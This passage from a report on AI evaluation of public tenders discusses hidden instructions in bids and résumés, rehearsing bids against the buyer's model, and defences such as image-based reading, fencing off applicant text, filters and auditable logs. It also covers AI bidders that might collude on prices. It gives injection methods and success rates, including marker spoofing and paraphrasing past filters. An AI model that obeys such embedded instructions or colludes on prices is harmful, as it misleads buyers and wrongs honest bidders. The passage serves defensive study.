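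Neither account shows that the hidden text changed a decision. The Brazilian court punished the lawyers for the attempt, which is easier to prove than an effect on the outcome. A hidden instruction stays in the submitted file, where an auditor can find it years later with a better detector. Hiding instructions is therefore riskier than privately asking an official for favorable treatment, provided that buyers keep the original files and the law allows penalties for attempts.

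### Removing the hidden text

The easiest protection is to let the model read only what a person would see. Keuper hid text in a paper and gave the file to several programs. Those that extracted the file's text kept the hidden words, while those that read an image of the page did not pick them up. Thomson Reuters describes using the same method in its legal software, which it is promoting. Reading from images removes hidden keywords as well as hidden instructions because it works regardless of the wording of the hidden text.

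Software that looks for suspicious wording does much worse. Zhang and colleagues tried three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. One detector found seven of the 100 and another found five. The third found 87 but flagged about 9,700 of the 10,000 résumés. A hidden list of skills reads just like a visible one, so a detector that sees only the words can hardly tell them apart. The comparison somewhat favors Zhang and colleagues' own two detectors, because the 100 were résumés those detectors had already caught.

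### Fencing off the applicant's text

A buyer can also tell the model which part of the prompt comes from the applicant. The software puts markers around that part, and the instructions tell the model to assess everything between them and never treat it as an order. The software must also delete any copies of the markers from the applicant's text, or a bidder could insert an end marker and add text after it that appears to come from outside the application.

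*ResumeShield* (Barach, 2026) compared this fence with several filters. Barach added instructions to 72 made-up résumés in nine ways, most of them invisible to a reader. Half of the instructions used familiar wording, and Barach paraphrased the other half to evade filtering.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Delete wording that looks like an instruction | 61.1% |
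| Delete text that a browser would not display | 33.3% |
| Both, and clean up disguised characters | 16.7% |
| Fence only, with no filters | 0% |

Only paraphrased attacks survived all the filters. An instruction can always be rephrased, and a filter must detect it to remove it, whereas the fence does not depend on detection.

However, the 0% came from a simple program that followed instructions outside the fence and ignored those inside it, so the fence was bound to work. Barach acknowledges that this doesn't measure how a real model behaves, and expects a fence to work only partially on real models. The filter results are a little more informative, although they depend on which tricks Barach chose to include.

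In tests on real models, Roy and colleagues report that setting the résumé apart from the instructions cut the rate at which models followed instructions embedded in it from about 96% to below 6%. They tried a plain warning, markers around the text, a special character in place of every space, and an encoded version of the whole résumé. The warning alone was enough for GPT-OSS-120B, but Nemotron-3-Ultra kept following the embedded instructions even when the special character separated every word. A buyer therefore has to test the defence on the model it uses, and again when the model changes.

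Adding a short warning to the instructions can also help against some visible tricks but not others. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph telling the model to distrust later additions that contradict the main document. Successful attacks in the research-paper scenario fell from 13 of 45 to none. In the vendor scenario they fell from six to one, which could be chance. Models gave away the password as often as before.

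### Second opinions and written reasons

Another defence is to use several judges. In one study reviewed by Al Masoud and colleagues, attackers got past single defences 32–67% of the time, but committees of seven different models cut the success rate to 10–19%. As with a panel of human judges, the attacker has to get past more than one member, but the same text may work on several models without extra effort.

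The survey also reports that attackers find it easier to inflate a score than to win a direct comparison between two texts, so a buyer might ask the model to compare bids instead of scoring each one. But when Roy and colleagues had four models pick the better of two résumés, all four chose the stronger one more often when it came second, and two picked it less than half the time when it came first. A buyer can run each comparison in both orders and treat a changed answer as a tie, though this doubles the number of comparisons.

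A reviewer could catch many successful attacks by comparing the model's written reasons with the résumé. In all 93 cases where an unauthorised request from a user or an instruction in a résumé reversed the model's decision, the written justification also contained a new error. When the decision stayed the same, this happened in only 8 of 2,098 cases. Reading the reasons without the résumé is not enough, because when a model wrongly shortlists someone, its justification may also list every requirement as met.

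None of these defences detects an ordinary false claim. If B's plan says its supervisors have ten years of experience when they have two, the claim is visible and contains no instruction, and the model assesses it as the town intended. Barach treats such claims as a problem of truthfulness and leaves them out of the test. The town has to check them against references, records or the work itself, as it would if a person had scored the plan.

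### Bids that a model writes

Bidders can also use AI to write their bids. If the buyer's model gives higher scores to AI-written text, a firm gains points by using AI even if its offer stays the same.

The Estonian exam study hints at such a preference. Karjus and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 20 essays for the twelfth-grade exam and then grade them. Nineteen received the full 27 points and one received 26. The same model gave students' essays an average of 18.2 points, while human examiners gave them about 14.

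No human graded the 20 essays GPT-4.1 wrote, so they may actually have been better. GPT-4.1 had also received the grading criteria, rewritten as advice, before writing them, much like a bid writer who knows the scoring guide. Separating a preference for model-written text from real quality would require both people and models to grade essays written by people and by models. Karjus and colleagues do cite earlier studies in which models rewarded fluent writing over deeper reasoning, a tendency that would favour model-written bids.

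The advantage should shrink as more firms use the same tools. Barach cites experiments in which added self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them did it, but stopped working once it became widespread. Once every firm's cleaning plan reads well, the town can learn less from the quality score about which firms clean well.

### Rehearsing against the buyer's model

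A firm that knows which public model the town uses can paste the scoring guide and its draft into the same model, read the score, revise the draft and repeat until the score stops rising. Bidders have always asked colleagues to read their drafts, but previously they could not test drafts on the town's own evaluator.

Jain and colleagues provide the closest evidence on how much rehearsal helps. In three of their scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 attacks. Attackers that had the same number of attempts but could not see the earlier ones never succeeded.

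They also replayed the text from successful attacks. It worked again on the same model 67% of the time, but on other models only 12% of the time. This suggests that a buyer could make rehearsal less effective by keeping its choice of model secret. But text that had worked on GPT-5.4 also worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while text that had worked on Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. A firm that rehearses against a strong model may therefore be well prepared for a weaker one, so secrecy may help least when the buyer has chosen a weak model.

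These figures probably overstate what a bidder could achieve. Jain and colleagues replayed whole series of attempts, whereas a firm submits one bid. The attackers also practised on the same set-up they were trying to beat, while a bidder would have to guess the town's instructions to the model. Finally, the attackers were trying to make the model break a rule, so the results do not measure how many points an honest firm could gain by rehearsing an ordinary proposal.

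### Software that chooses the price

The owners of Brazil's bidding bots still decided how low to bid, but an AI bidder could decide that itself. *ProcureGym* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates such bidders in China's national drug tenders, where the government announces a volume and a maximum price, and several of the lowest bidders share the contract.

The simulation recreates tenders for 325 drugs from seven rounds. Each simulated firm has its own production cost and must bid between that cost and the maximum price. Wang and colleagues compared three kinds of bidder. One used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which bids earn the most. Another was a language model, Qwen3-235B, that reasoned about its bid in words, and the third followed fixed rules. They then checked how often the simulated winners matched the real ones:

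| Type of bidder | Match with actual winners |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 75% |
| Language model | 66% |
| Fixed rules | 64% |

The language model may have picked winners no better than chance. For most of the drugs, between half and four fifths of the potential bidders win, so a program that picked winners at random would also get between half and four fifths of them right. The simulated prices followed the real ones closely, with rank correlations of 0.85 to 0.88 for all types of bidder, but this is partly because every bid had to lie between the firm's cost and the maximum price for that drug.

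The reinforcement-learning bidders also earned higher simulated profits than the others. A firm with enough past tenders to train on might therefore gain more from a program trained on one kind of auction than from asking a general-purpose model for a price. A buyer could also use ProcureGym to test a rule before adopting it. In the simulation, a higher maximum price led to higher bids and profits, and a larger guaranteed volume led to lower ones.

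The comparison covers prices, winners and profits, but not collusion. The experiments would also be a poor test of collusion because they use a single round of bidding, so bidders have no chance to retaliate. A better test would run many auctions with the same AI bidders and compare their prices with those of firms that compete. It should include bidders that run on the same model, since they might settle on similar prices without communicating. The tests that economists developed for Japanese cartels use only the bids, so they could flag such a pattern. But an authority that had to prove an agreement might find no calls or e-mails like those the police recorded in Turin.

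## AI evaluators in government use and the first disputes over them

Governments have begun to use AI evaluators on real bids, usually to assist the officials who make the decision. US Special Operations Command told bidders in one solicitation that AI might summarise their proposals, check them against the requirements and highlight "areas of potential strength, weakness, or risk", but that government staff would make every final judgement. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* points out that when officials weigh quality against price, strengths and weaknesses are almost the whole basis for the award. A tool that drafts them can therefore affect the result even when officials choose the winner.

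### What American agencies disclose

In 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told civilian agencies to publish a yearly list of their AI uses. Agencies must mark a use as "high-impact" if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. High-impact uses need extra safeguards, and an agency that plans one for a tender must say so in the solicitation.

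These lists contain little information about bid evaluation. In *Disclosure for thee but not for me*, Timm counted more than 50 uses of generative AI and similar tools for procurement or administration in the 2026 lists. Agencies had marked only one as high-impact, a Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) tool for claims and financial decisions. The unmarked ones include a health department tool that helps draft technical evaluations. Only a handful of solicitations include a warning that AI may evaluate bids, and all of them come from the Defense Department, which is exempt from OMB's rules.

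Timm, a lawyer who represents contractors in bid protests, has no doubt that bid evaluation is high-impact. This is debatable for a tool that only checks for missing forms, and a lost contract may not count as an effect on a firm's rights. But even such a tool can eliminate a bidder before anyone reads its proposal. Timm also cites a June 2026 finding by the VA's inspector general that the department's leaders had wrongly compared AI chat tools to a search engine. That review covered clinical use, so it is only indirect evidence about procurement.

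### Albania's AI minister

Albania's government launched Diella as a chatbot for public services in January 2025, and in September Prime Minister Edi Rama presented it as a cabinet minister in charge of procurement. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

By late 2026, Diella did not appear to have evaluated any tenders. At a press conference that year, Rama said that experts had written 450 pages of technical specifications for an AI procurement system, that the World Bank had raised no objections, and that the government was now ready to start building it, according to the transcript from the Albanian Government Council of Ministers. An IT expert told DW there was no public evidence that Diella was making decisions autonomously.

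The planned system would cover procurement from market research to contract monitoring, including drafting specifications and evaluating bids. It would collect firms' documents from more than 40 public registries, which would make forgery harder, as South Korea's platform does. In an earlier speech, also published by the Albanian Government Council of Ministers, Rama said that a human commission would still make the final decision and that anyone could review each step by hand. These safeguards are sensible, but they mean Diella would assist officials who could still take bribes. If Diella drafts the specifications, an official instructing it could also tailor them to one firm, as officials in Guangdong did with scoring criteria.

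Diella's developer, the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), is under criminal investigation. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors obtained security measures against eight people, including the agency's director and deputy director, according to Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025). The prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the director, the deputy and two technology company owners face charges, but that prosecutors had not indicted any of them by August 2026. The allegedly rigged tenders do not include Diella's development.

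Prosecutors also suspect that someone kidnapped a technology entrepreneur in 2025 and threatened to kill them unless they withdrew appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. An incorruptible evaluator would not prevent this, because the alleged threat was meant to stop a losing bidder from challenging the results.

### The weakness in Trax's proposal

The best-known dispute over an AI evaluator concerns a contract to support weapons testing at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Trax International lost to Southwest Range Services, which already did the work. Trax protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional watchdog that also decides bid protests. GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026) gives the Army's ratings:

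| | Trax | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | Outstanding (1 significant strength, 2 strengths) | Outstanding (2 significant strengths, 4 strengths) |
| Continuity of operations | Good (2 strengths, 1 weakness) | Outstanding (3 significant strengths) |
| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Small business participation | Outstanding | Outstanding |
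| Evaluated cost | $420.0 million | $449.4 million |

Under the published rules, the other factors together counted for significantly more than cost. The deciding official concluded that Southwest Range's proposal was worth an extra $29.4 million.

The dispute over AI is about the one weakness the evaluators assigned to Trax's proposal. They wrote that Trax planned to reorganise the existing staff by mirroring the range's own structure. Trax replied that the section on staff contained no such plan and that the proposal mentioned mirroring only once, in a different section. The Army conceded that it had assigned the weakness by mistake, but called the error harmless.

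GAO agreed and denied the protest in May 2026. To win, a protester must show that it would have had a substantial chance of getting the contract without the error. The deciding official had listed the weakness but gave only Southwest Range's strengths as reasons for preferring its proposal. The weakness also fell under the less important of two quality criteria. GAO's decision doesn't mention AI.

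Trax sued in the US Court of Federal Claims in late July, with AI central to its case. In its complaint, Trax calls the weakness "a classic AI hallucination", meaning a false statement that a language model presents as fact, and argues that removing it could have changed the award, according to Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*. Trax wants the court to order a new evaluation. The Army has stated that the deciding official did not use AI. But Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army's use of AI in contract award could increase transparency* reports that, according to Trax, the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board did. The case appears to be pending as of early December 2026.

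The public evidence that AI caused the mistake is thin. The proposal mentioned mirroring, and a hurried person could have attached it to the wrong section as easily as a model could. Trax has a better argument about the strengths. It says that the deciding official simply adopted the board's findings, and that the Army's records do not show whether a person or a model identified Southwest Range's strengths. A model can also overlook a strength, which is harder to notice than an invented weakness because it leaves no false sentence in the evaluation. GAO found that the strengths Trax challenged were reasonable, but the board could still have missed strengths in Trax's proposal.

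### Salient's abandoned allegation

An earlier protest by Salient CRGT was less successful. Salient alleged that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had improperly relied on AI instead of its own evaluators when judging bids for a cloud-computing order. Salient had bid about $550 million and received the lowest rating on two of the three rated quality factors, while the winner had bid about $472 million and received the highest rating on all three.

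The agency responded that "human evaluators" had assessed the bids. Salient did not dispute this in its next filing, so GAO treated the allegation as abandoned and dismissed it, according to a footnote in GAO's *Salient CRGT, Inc* (2026). Timm attributes Salient's silence to a lack of evidence, which is plausible, but GAO gives no reason for it. The allegation probably would not have changed the result. GAO found that even with the highest ratings, Salient would have offered equal quality at a much higher price, and the agency had already turned down another firm in that position.

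Timm wrote in mid-2026 that no protest over AI evaluation had yet led to a decision on the merits.

### What an unsaved answer can hide

Both disputes are about possible errors and what the agency must disclose. Neither firm accused its rival of steering a model, and no public award is known to have changed because a bidder steered an AI evaluator. The lack of known cases is weak evidence that this has never happened, because agencies seldom disclose that they use a model and may not keep its output. The Special Operations Command described its tool as "an output-only system" and told bidders that it does not save the reports the tool generates.

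Suppose the town in the school-cleaning tender uses a model to summarise each bid, and firm B hides an instruction to the model in its plan. The summary then describes B's staffing as exceptional. An evaluator who trusts the summary records a strength in their own words, and the town deletes the summary. When firm A protests, the judge sees published weights and a signed explanation from a person, as they would if B had written the best plan.

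Even if an auditor later found the hidden instruction in B's original file, A would have to show that it had affected the score. Running the model again would help only if the town had recorded which version and instructions it used, and the model might still answer differently the second time.

Missing records also help dishonest officials, who could run the model ten times, keep the answer that favours a friend and delete the rest. And a firm wrongly accused of steering the model lacks the records that could clear its name.

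American agencies already risk losing a protest if they document an evaluation badly. In a case that did not involve AI, GAO upheld protests against an $815 million intelligence order because the record did not support the technical evaluation. The agency had to evaluate the bids again with adequate documentation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amentum, SOS Win Protest of General Dynamics Intelligence Award* (2026). Ira Rushing, a lawyer quoted by Federal News Network, expects the same standard to apply to AI, so that an agency would have to show that a person meaningfully reviewed the AI's output.

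Smalley (2026), in *Evaluating contract bids with AI?*, suggests a practical test. An agency should be able to produce, without advance notice, a record of what happened in a decision from six months ago, an explanation of the decision and a way to challenge it. Smalley works for a company that sells AI to defence agencies and may benefit from such a requirement, but the test is good.

Agencies may resist saving the model's answers, because a losing bidder can use a saved record in court. In Chile, officials responded to audits by choosing procedures with fewer steps for auditors to check. An agency could similarly avoid embarrassing records by not saving the answers, unless a rule makes a missing record worse for the agency than an embarrassing one.

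### What a buyer may keep secret

The law limits how much of an award rule a buyer can hide. In April 2025, a US court vacated a $1.1 billion Army contract for security services in Germany and ordered the Army to reevaluate the two companies' proposals. The Army had judged Continuity Global's past performance partly on unstated criteria, according to Bloomberg Law's *Security Firm Succeeds in Protest of $1.1 Billion Army Award* (2025).

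American buyers don't have to list every detail they may take into account. In a case that Timm describes, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration paid a 15% premium partly because the winner planned to use an AI tool to keep documents up to date. The published criteria did not mention AI, but GAO found the tool closely enough related to them for the agency to consider it.

In *TNS Dimarso* (2016), decided under an earlier procurement directive, the EU Court of Justice held that a buyer must publish its criteria and their weights but need not publish the method it uses to score and rank bids against them. The method must not change the published criteria or weights, and the buyer should normally choose it before opening the bids.

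These cases concerned human evaluators, but they suggest what a buyer could keep secret when it uses a model. Suppose the town publishes a criterion for staff training worth 20 points. If its secret prompt also instructs the model to favor firms with an office in the town, the prompt contains an unpublished criterion. A prompt that explains how to distinguish good training plans from poor ones is closer to a scoring method, which an EU buyer may be able to keep secret.

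The town can publish its criteria without revealing the name of the model or the sample bids it uses to test it. Withholding these details makes it harder for bidders to try out drafts on the model, while honest firms still know what the town values. Publishing the criteria also avoids much of the harm that secrecy caused in the loan simulation, where qualified borrowers failed because they misjudged the rule.

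But a model can also apply a criterion that nobody wrote. If it gives longer plans higher scores, length affects the award even though neither the notice nor the prompt mentions it. A losing bidder would need test results to prove this, and a court could let the bidder's lawyers examine them in confidence. GAO already uses protective orders to limit who can see confidential records in a protest, and did so in the Trax and Salient cases.

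### Who should disclose what

Procurement lawyers and industry representatives have called on the FAR Council, which maintains the Federal Acquisition Regulation (the main US procurement rulebook), to set a common federal standard. No federal acquisition rule yet covers how agencies may use AI to evaluate bids, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). Without one, contractors have difficulty proving that an agency broke the law, and agencies cannot be sure that their procedures will survive a protest.

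Alan Chvotkin, another lawyer quoted by Federal News Network, wants solicitations to state whether and where an agency will use AI, and how people will check its output. Chvotkin expects this to change little about how firms write proposals, but accepts that the effect could depend on whether AI checks compliance or evaluates quality. As far as gaming is concerned, the main argument against disclosure is that a firm has more reason to write for a model if it knows the model will score its text. The risk seems acceptable if the agency discloses the model's task but not its name or prompts. Agencies also save time by disclosing less, and Timm suspects this is why they avoid the high-impact label.

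Other proposals would require bidders to disclose their own use of AI. The Department of Commerce's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)*, which is not formal policy, offers a model clause that buyers can add to a solicitation. Bidders would have to say which tools they used, what the tools contributed and how people checked the result, or risk exclusion. The framework cites a 2024 survey in which some agencies reported 40% more proposals, nearly 90% of them non-compliant, and attributes the increase to AI.

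Disclosure may help evaluators decide what to check, but it does not show whether a proposal is true. A firm must report using AI even if it describes its experience accurately, and staff can invent references without using AI. If almost every bidder uses AI, the disclosures will also do little to distinguish them. The framework also mentions interviews and oral presentations, which test more directly whether a firm understands what it has submitted.

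The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has a separate clause on AI in government contracts. The June 2026 draft would have required contractors to disclose generative AI they used to perform a contract. Timm objected to the cost and complained that GSA had proposed no matching duty for itself. GSA incorporated some public comments and issued the clause around the start of October, without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives 19 October as the effective date. Some commenters on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

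### Checking a model that stays secret

A buyer could keep its model secret from bidders and still let an auditor check how it was used. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) proposes a way to do this for research grants, where a model scores applications and a human panel decides. The method relies on a protected area of a computer chip that even the computer's operator cannot look inside, and on hashes, which are short codes that change if the file they were computed from is changed.

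The evaluation has five steps:

1. Software records a hash of the original application. It then removes text that a reader would not see, looks for passages that resemble instructions to a model, and logs anything suspicious. It also records a hash of the cleaned text.
2. The protected area starts up, and the chip computes a combined hash of the program, the model, the scoring guide and the prompt template. It signs the result. An outside verifier compares this with a list of approved hashes that the agency published when it adopted the policy.
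3. Inside the protected area, the software checks that it has received the right cleaned text. The model then produces scores and written reasons.
4. The software puts the hashes, the scores, the reasons and a trusted timestamp into one record, and signs it before it leaves the protected area.
5. The agency adds the record to a log in which any later change or deletion is detectable.

If an applicant appeals, an auditor who cannot see the model can still check that the signatures are genuine, that the agency used the approved model and scoring guide, and that it evaluated the file the applicant submitted. The auditor can also check that nobody changed the scores afterwards and that the record is older than the dispute.

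The list of approved hashes also commits the agency to its rule. In several of the theoretical models discussed earlier, a decider does better by fixing a rule in advance but is later tempted to change it. With the list in place, an agency that switched scoring guides after reading the applications would be caught, even though applicants had never seen either guide.

Bicakci cautions that the record does not prove that an evaluation was fair or correct. A biased model, a scoring guide written for one applicant, or a false claim about past work would pass every check. The cleaning step may also miss new ways of hiding text. Unless the system automatically logs every run, an official could evaluate an application several times and submit only the most convenient record.

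Publishing the hashes could also reveal which model the agency uses. If it is an open-weight model, an applicant can download the likely candidates, compute their hashes and see which one matches the list. The agency could prevent this by adding a secret random number to the model file before computing the hash and giving that number only to the auditor.

Bicakci treats the scoring guide as confidential, so the proposal would need a further change for public tenders. A buyer would still have to publish its criteria and, in the EU, their weights. An independent reader would also have to compare the confidential guide with the published criteria, because a matching hash shows only that the guide is the approved one.

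Nobody is known to have used the proposed design for real applications. Bicakci expects the protected area to slow the model down, but does not measure by how much. The checks also depend on the chip maker's security and on who keeps the list of approved hashes. If the agency keeps it alone, it can approve a bad guide as easily as a good one, so Bicakci would prefer that an independent body keep the list.
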